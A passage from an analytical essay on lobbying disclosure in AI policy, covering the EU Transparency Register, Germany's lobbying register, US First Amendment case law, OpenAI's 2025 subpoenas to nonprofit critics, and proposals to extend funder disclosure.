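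No lobbying register would have exposed the conflict. Registers record people who try to influence an institution for a client, but in this case the client was the institution itself. The 2021 agreement excludes submissions made under a contract with the institutions, much as the LDA excludes communications required by a federal contract. Wavestone's work for Microsoft would not appear either, because installing software isn't lobbying. CEPS's entry could list its corporate members, but a €30,000 fee would exceed 10 percent of the budget only at an organization with an annual budget below €300,000. Even if the members were listed, someone would have to connect them with the contract.

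A dispute over Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, raises the same difficulty. The Commission said he would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026). The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry, which Transparency International EU welcomed (*TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). Snabe isn't lobbying the Commission, so his interests fall under its ethics rules.

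### Complaints and sanctions

Anyone can complain that a registrant has broken the code of conduct. The complaint must come within a year, include evidence that a breach is reasonably probable, and give the complainant's name. A junior consultant who wanted to report that her firm had left out an AI client would therefore have to identify herself to the joint secretariat that runs the Register.

The secretariat gives the registrant 20 working days to respond to a complaint. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it in that time, the case ends and the registrant stays on the register. A consultancy could therefore leave out a client, wait for someone to notice, and then add the name with no further penalty. This rule makes sense for honest mistakes, which are probably common, but it gives registrants little reason to be accurate from the start.

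For serious or uncorrected breaches, the secretariat can remove an organization from the Register, bar it from returning for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the decision. The organization can ask the heads of the three institutions' administrations for a review, and then go to the EU's Court of Justice or the Ombudsman. There are no fines. Removal ends a lobbyist's meetings with senior officials and takes away its passes, which could hurt the business of a consultancy that sells access, but an organization that only runs advertisements would lose almost nothing.

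In *From Big Tech to Big Pharma*, Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament who has long campaigned for stricter lobbying rules, argues that the system has no effective sanctions. His criticism applies most strongly to organizations that never register, because the complaints procedure covers only registrants and the secretariat can't punish a coalition by removing it from a register it never joined.

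Most of the secretariat's work is routine checks. Navarro and colleagues report that it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024. By mid-November 2025 it had made more than 6,000 checks of new applications but only about 1,800 of existing entries, a rate that would cover roughly a tenth of existing entries in a year. The number of new applications may have left staff less time for existing registrants. They screen newcomers fairly closely. Only 4,112 organizations joined in all of 2025, so many of the 6,000 checks must have ended in rejection, delay or a second look.

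After one complaint, the Ombudsman's office also suggested that the Transparency Register's secretariat investigate thoroughly and seek more information from registrants. The secretariat replied in its *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat* that it already did so.

### Germany's list of legislative projects

Lobbying on EU law also takes place in national capitals, because national governments vote on EU law in the Council. Germany has its own register, which covers lobbying of its parliament, the Bundestag, and the federal government. Organizations that lobby regularly must by law register and list the particular laws they are trying to influence.

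The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a nonprofit company, lists both the EU regulation and the German bill to implement it, which the cabinet approved in February 2026, in its entry *AI Act* (2026). It attaches the three position papers it sent to officials, with dates and recipients. It sent two to members of the Bundestag in March 2025. The third, 15 pages long, went in July 2025 to members, party groups and committees, and to the ministries for finance, digital affairs, research and the economy.

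Anyone can open the papers and read what the institute wanted, which neither an LD-2 nor an EU entry has to disclose. But the entry lists only ministries, not the officials who received the paper, and it doesn't give the cost of this piece of work. Disclosure can also be late. The third paper's reference number appears to include a filing date of June 30, 2026, almost a year after the institute sent it.

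Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers on the code of practice that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk that developers need not always check. The next draft of the code made that change. The EU Register did not require either company to publish its paper, and the public learned of the papers through a leak. If the companies had sent similar papers about a law to a German ministry, they would probably have had to upload them.

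### Plans to change the rules

The three institutions agreed to review the Register by July 2025. A high-level working group published its minutes and a list of possible changes that November (EU Transparency Register).

A separate directive, proposed by the Commission in 2023, would legally require organizations to register nationally if they try to influence policy in the EU on behalf of a non-EU country. A consultancy working for a foreign government on AI rules would have to register even if it never wanted a meeting in Brussels. An American AI company lobbying for itself would normally fall outside the directive, as would a nonprofit that merely received money from abroad.

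The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025) records comments from 15 governments on a compromise text. Estonia worried that the directive would place a heavy burden on national authorities and that governments could run influence campaigns through their embassies, which would stay exempt. It also wanted protection for trade secrets, but Finland warned that such an exception could become a loophole. Malta said several issues had to be settled before a final compromise. The governments were still negotiating on December 5, 2025, and the directive can't become law until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text.

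## The arguments over disclosing who pays

Supporters of wider disclosure make much the same argument in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels. It has three premises:

1. Officials and the public can judge a message about a law better when they know who paid for it.
2. Outsourcing the work hides who paid.
3. A rule can reveal the payer at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, lawmakers should extend disclosure to the campaigns the rules don't currently cover. Critics dispute each premise, and their strongest case is against the third.

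### Whether the payer's name helps

An argument is right or wrong whoever pays for it. An amendment to a chatbot bill has the same effect whether OpenAI or a parents' group drafted it, and a reader who learns the drafter's name may stop thinking about the amendment. Opponents of disclosure often point out that Hamilton, Madison and Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius".

The usual reply is that officials can't check most of what they hear. A Senate aide with 20 minutes for a meeting has to trust that a safety test would cost what a company says, or that parents want a particular bill. Knowing who is paying helps her decide how much to trust these claims. This matters most when the message is about who supports something, because the supporters are then the evidence. Two groups quit OpenAI's child safety coalition after learning who funded it, although its principles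 hadn't changed.

The payer's name can also mislead. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. It also belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that wants the foundation to be more independent of the company. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. Someone who knew only about the grant might take PICO for an ally of OpenAI. Readers are still better informed if the grant is disclosed, but the payer's name alone doesn't establish a group's position.

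### Whether outsourcing hides the payer

Contracting out advocacy hides less than critics of lobbying often assume. People who only draft amendments don't appear in federal filings, whether they are employees or contractors, and hiring an outside lobbyist can make a small nonprofit's lobbying public sooner.

Supporters of disclosure have a stronger argument when they focus on the cases where payers are hidden. This happens when the money goes through an organization that acts in its own name, such as a coalition or a 501(c)(4), or when the message is aimed at the public rather than officials.

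Outsourcing can also hide who received the money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint, filed on May 5, 2026, alleging that two committees in the Leading the Future network used shell companies to conceal their spending. The network's largest donors were already on the public record, so a new rule on disclosing payers would not reveal the recipients.

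### The constitutional limits

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts how far a disclosure rule can go. Most of the law comes from four court decisions.

*United States v. Harriss* (1954) concerned a 1946 lobbying law that the LDA later replaced. Prosecutors had charged several people and a farm group with failing to report money they spent to influence legislation on farm prices, including the cost of getting other people to write to Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to three, but only by reading it narrowly to cover people who aimed to influence legislation through direct communication with members of Congress. The Court counted an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" as direct pressure. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much."

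In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state was trying to expel the civil rights organization, and an Alabama court fined it $100,000 for refusing an order to hand over its membership lists. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names had previously become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama said it needed the lists to decide whether the NAACP had broken a law on registering out-of-state organizations, but the names of ordinary members had little bearing on that question.

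The National Association of Manufacturers relied on that precedent when it challenged the 2007 rule on affiliated organizations. It argued that if lobbying forms named its members, they would face boycotts and harassment and be less willing to take part. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the rule and said it would survive even the strictest constitutional test. The association had offered only a general fear of reprisals, without evidence comparable to the NAACP's. The court also rejected the argument that the rule was invalid because it left many other funders unnamed, since Congress could deal with part of a problem.

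By contrast, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the IRS form naming their largest donors. The vote was six to three, and the ruling covered all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. California was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. It collected names from tens of thousands of charities each year and hardly ever used them to start a fraud investigation. After *Bonta*, a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to the government's reason for it.

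*Taylor* makes the present federal rule on disclosing coalition members fairly safe. A rule that named every member paying a large sum for lobbying would probably survive too, since Congress would again be asking who was paying. A rule that named every member of an association, including companies that joined for its conferences, would be much harder to defend after *Bonta*.

Whether a rule can require disclosure of donors likely depends on the connection between their gifts and the lobbying. New York's rule on sources of funding covers money that supports lobbying, and it remains in force. The provision that a federal judge struck down in 2019 covered donors to charities that had only supported another group's lobbying.

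Advertising is the least settled of the three. Under *Harriss*, Congress has some room to require disclosure from campaigns that pay to generate letters and calls. But an advertisement that only argues for a point of view looks more like the anonymous leaflets about a school tax that the Court protected in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The Court distinguished those leaflets from lobbying, where undisclosed direct access to officials could create an appearance of corruption. It is therefore sensible for a legislature to draw the line where California and New York do, at advertisements that include a call to action.

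### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI demanded to know who was paying its critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. Several nonprofits also opposed the change, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were funding them.

According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025), OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary suggested in a letter that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was repeating Musk's arguments. CANI's spokesperson replied that Musk did not fund it and that its funders included the Harvard professor Larry Lessig.

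OpenAI then turned to subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received them by mid-October. The recipients included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

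OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. As Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the company asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, with dates and amounts, and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. It asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law, then still a bill. It reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about SB 1047 and about a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

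OpenAI argued that it was defending itself. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. O'Leary said the effort aimed to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). The suspicion had some basis for one subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had publicly given it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.

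There was little basis for suspecting that Musk funded some of the other groups. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from him. Johnston, of the Midas Project, said his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year and had once written that Musk ran his AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", as Futurism reported. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk.

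The nonprofits mostly objected to the scope of OpenAI's demands. Johnston told Field he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but the demands covered confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and private details of people who had signed an open letter. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Calvin drew a similar distinction. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked Encode only about its funders and any contact with Musk, someone might have argued that OpenAI was acting in good faith.

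The subpoenas burdened even groups that handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached afterwards turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called the requests "chilling" and found it hard to see their relevance to the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

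In August 2025 a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much material OpenAI was seeking. On August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode told OpenAI that it would not turn over any documents and had heard nothing more by October.

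On May 18, 2026, the judge dismissed Musk's claims after a jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because the case was decided on a deadline, who had funded the nonprofits didn't affect the result.

The episode supports opponents of disclosure in one respect. A list of funders is more useful to a rich opponent than to an ordinary reader, and the opponent can use the demand for it as a weapon. A federal appeals court recognized this danger in a 2010 case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, ruling that the First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages from the other side in a lawsuit. Government demands raise similar problems, and in October 2026 a court stopped West Virginia's attorney general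 from enforcing a subpoena against environmental nonprofits (Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026)).

But a subpoena is a poor model for a disclosure law. OpenAI chose its targets, wrote its own questions and would have received the answers itself. A statute would require every group above a certain size, including OpenAI's own coalitions, to answer the same few questions publicly. The harms the nonprofits described came mostly from legal costs, lost insurance and the threat to confidential sources. A short public form naming large funders would cause few of these harms, though some donors might still prefer not to give.

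A dispute over California ballot measures in early 2026 bore more directly on disclosure. OpenAI wanted an investigation into the technology industry connections of Alexander Oldham, a Bay Area resident who had proposed AI measures. It also suggested he was linked to CANI, a group that was behind a separate measure and had not named all its backers. Oldham said he had never heard of the group. Anthropic said it opposed his measures and had nothing to do with them, and it rejected what looked like a personal attack on one of its employees. Oldham withdrew the measures in February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI" (SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026)). Voters had a fair interest in knowing whether a rival company was behind him, but if he was acting alone, other people's suspicion did him serious harm.

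### Small groups, unread filings and lobbyists who stop registering

Filing disclosure forms and responding to complaints take up a larger share of a one-person nonprofit's resources than of Microsoft's. In June 2025 the Fair Political Practices Commission's *No Action Closure Letter* (2025) ended a case against the Coalition of California Welfare Rights Organizations, which began after an anonymous complainant accused the group's director of failing to report all his lobbying. Investigators found that the allegation was false. The case number dates from 2023, so the group probably spent well over a year under investigation.

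A high enough threshold solves most of this. If a rule applied only to organizations that spent at least $100,000 a year on lobbying and related campaigns, it would not have covered the Midas Project, which could not have spent that much on its reported income. The threshold should depend only on the amount spent, without a test like New York's 3 percent of total spending.

Another objection is that there are already too many filings to read, and that more vague ones would add very little. But people seldom need to read them all. A reporter interested in one bill can search the text and open only the reports that mention it. The objection is still a good reason to improve the form's fields before requiring more people to fill it in.

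Stricter rules might also drive people off the register. Many lobbyists seem to have left it after the 2007 reform and carried on under other titles, which was legal because of a loophole in the definition of a lobbyist. Closing that loophole would have a different effect from only adding duties for people who stay registered. Offering benefits for registering also helps, as the EU's conditions on meetings have shown.

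Some supporters of disclosure think it achieves too little. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules for tracing money in elections, but it argues that a real solution requires overturning the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. Even voters who know who paid for an advertisement may never hear from anyone who disagrees with it.

### Dropping the 20 percent test

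Without the 20 percent test, anyone paid to make two lobbying contacts would count as a lobbyist once the money passed the threshold. The former committee director who called two Senate aides while spending most of her time on other work would have to register, as would chief executives who visit senators and the engineers now exempt under the test. Congress could still exempt the engineers by replacing the percentage with a per-person minimum of hours or pay, as Texas and California do.

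The change would not reach an adviser who leaves the lobbying calls to others. The For the People Act, a large bill on elections and ethics, addressed this by treating a paid adviser as having made a lobbying contact herself if she knew about it and had the authority to direct or substantially influence it. The House passed the bill in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never did. The rule would have covered a strategist who planned a campaign against an AI bill, but probably not a contractor who only marked up the bill's text on someone else's instructions.

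In 2011, a task force of the American Bar Association's administrative law section went further, recommending that the 20 percent test be dropped and that registrants have to identify outside firms that support their lobbying, for example with strategy or public relations. Identifying these firms would be the more useful change for AI campaigns, because clients would have to name a consultancy in their reports even if none of its staff ever met an official.

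### Naming every large funder of a coalition

A federal rule could require coalitions to name every US member that pays for their lobbying, even members that don't help direct it. Under that rule, the form for Americans for Practical AI, the invented coalition in the earlier example, would name the cloud provider as well as the model developer. If the form also listed the amounts, as in California, readers could see which company paid the most.

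The rule would need to cover individuals, or a company's founder could pay in the company's place. It would also have to trace money through other nonprofits. Otherwise a developer could give to a 501(c)(4) that passed the money to the coalition, and the form would name only the 501(c)(4). The rule should count only money meant for lobbying, both to satisfy *Bonta* and to avoid naming companies that joined a trade association for other reasons. Members could then avoid disclosure by calling their payments general dues, so regulators would need a rule for deciding what share of dues counts as lobbying money, like the calculation associations already make for tax purposes.

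Recent bills in Congress have been narrower. The Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley reintroduced in 2025, would make registrants name any foreign government or political party that helps plan or direct the lobbying, even if it pays nothing. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2023. The 2025 bill would not affect a coalition of American AI companies, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

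### Covering paid grassroots campaigns

Congress has twice come close to requiring disclosure of grassroots lobbying. In 1994, a lobbying reform bill died in the Senate after conservative and religious groups attacked its grassroots provisions as a threat to ordinary citizens who write to Congress. The LDA, passed the next year, left such provisions out.

The idea returned in January 2007 as section 220 of the Senate's ethics bill. It would have required a firm to register if clients paid it $25,000 or more in a quarter to get the public to contact federal officials. It exempted campaigns aimed at fewer than 500 people and an organization's messages to its own members. Public Citizen supported the section. Opponents, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the National Right to Life Committee, argued that it would burden groups that were merely informing the public. Senator Robert Bennett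 of Utah proposed removing it, and the Senate agreed by 55 votes to 43 on January 18. The rest of the bill became the 2007 reform.

Supporters could fairly say the critics exaggerated, because a citizen who wrote to a senator would have had nothing to file. The critics had a better point about small advocacy groups that hire a mailing firm, since $25,000 doesn't pay for much national advertising.

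A similar rule today would probably cover an agency paid to place advertisements with template letters, like American Edge Project's, if the agency's fees were high enough. It probably wouldn't cover the SM4 influencers, whose sample scripts didn't ask viewers to contact anyone. Congress could extend the rule to any paid message about a pending bill, but that would carry more constitutional risk. Congress would also have to require disclosure of the client's funders, or the public would learn only that Build American AI had hired SM4.

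### Splitting spending by issue

If registrants had to divide their lobbying income or expenses by issue, and the forms had a code for AI, readers could add up spending on AI lobbying directly.

This proposal would not require firms to name anyone new, so it raises few constitutional problems. Accurate figures would be hard to produce, because many firms charge a flat monthly fee, and a lobbyist who discusses export controls, energy and copyright in one meeting has no obvious way to divide the time among them. But rough shares would be enough. A firm that reported $60,000 and put AI at "more than half" would tell readers far more than it does now. Firms already have to make a similar division between their lobbying and their other work.

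Companies would find it harder, because their totals also include staff, travel and dues. Even so, an estimate for Meta that separated AI from children's safety and privacy would be useful.

### Making the EU register a binding law

A binding EU law could require everyone who lobbies the institutions to register, whether or not they want a pass or a meeting with a manager. It would close the gap for coalitions that only advertise, publish research or meet members of the Parliament. It could also impose fines, which can reach €50,000 under Germany's lobbying law.

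The main obstacle is legal, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. One article allows laws on how the EU's administration works, but it doesn't clearly extend to lobbying of the Parliament's elected members. Another lets the EU fill gaps in its powers, but only if every national government agrees. The directive on lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries avoids the problem by relying on the EU's powers over the internal market.

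A binding law would not by itself improve what registrants declare, since legislators could keep the present cost bands and yearly figures.
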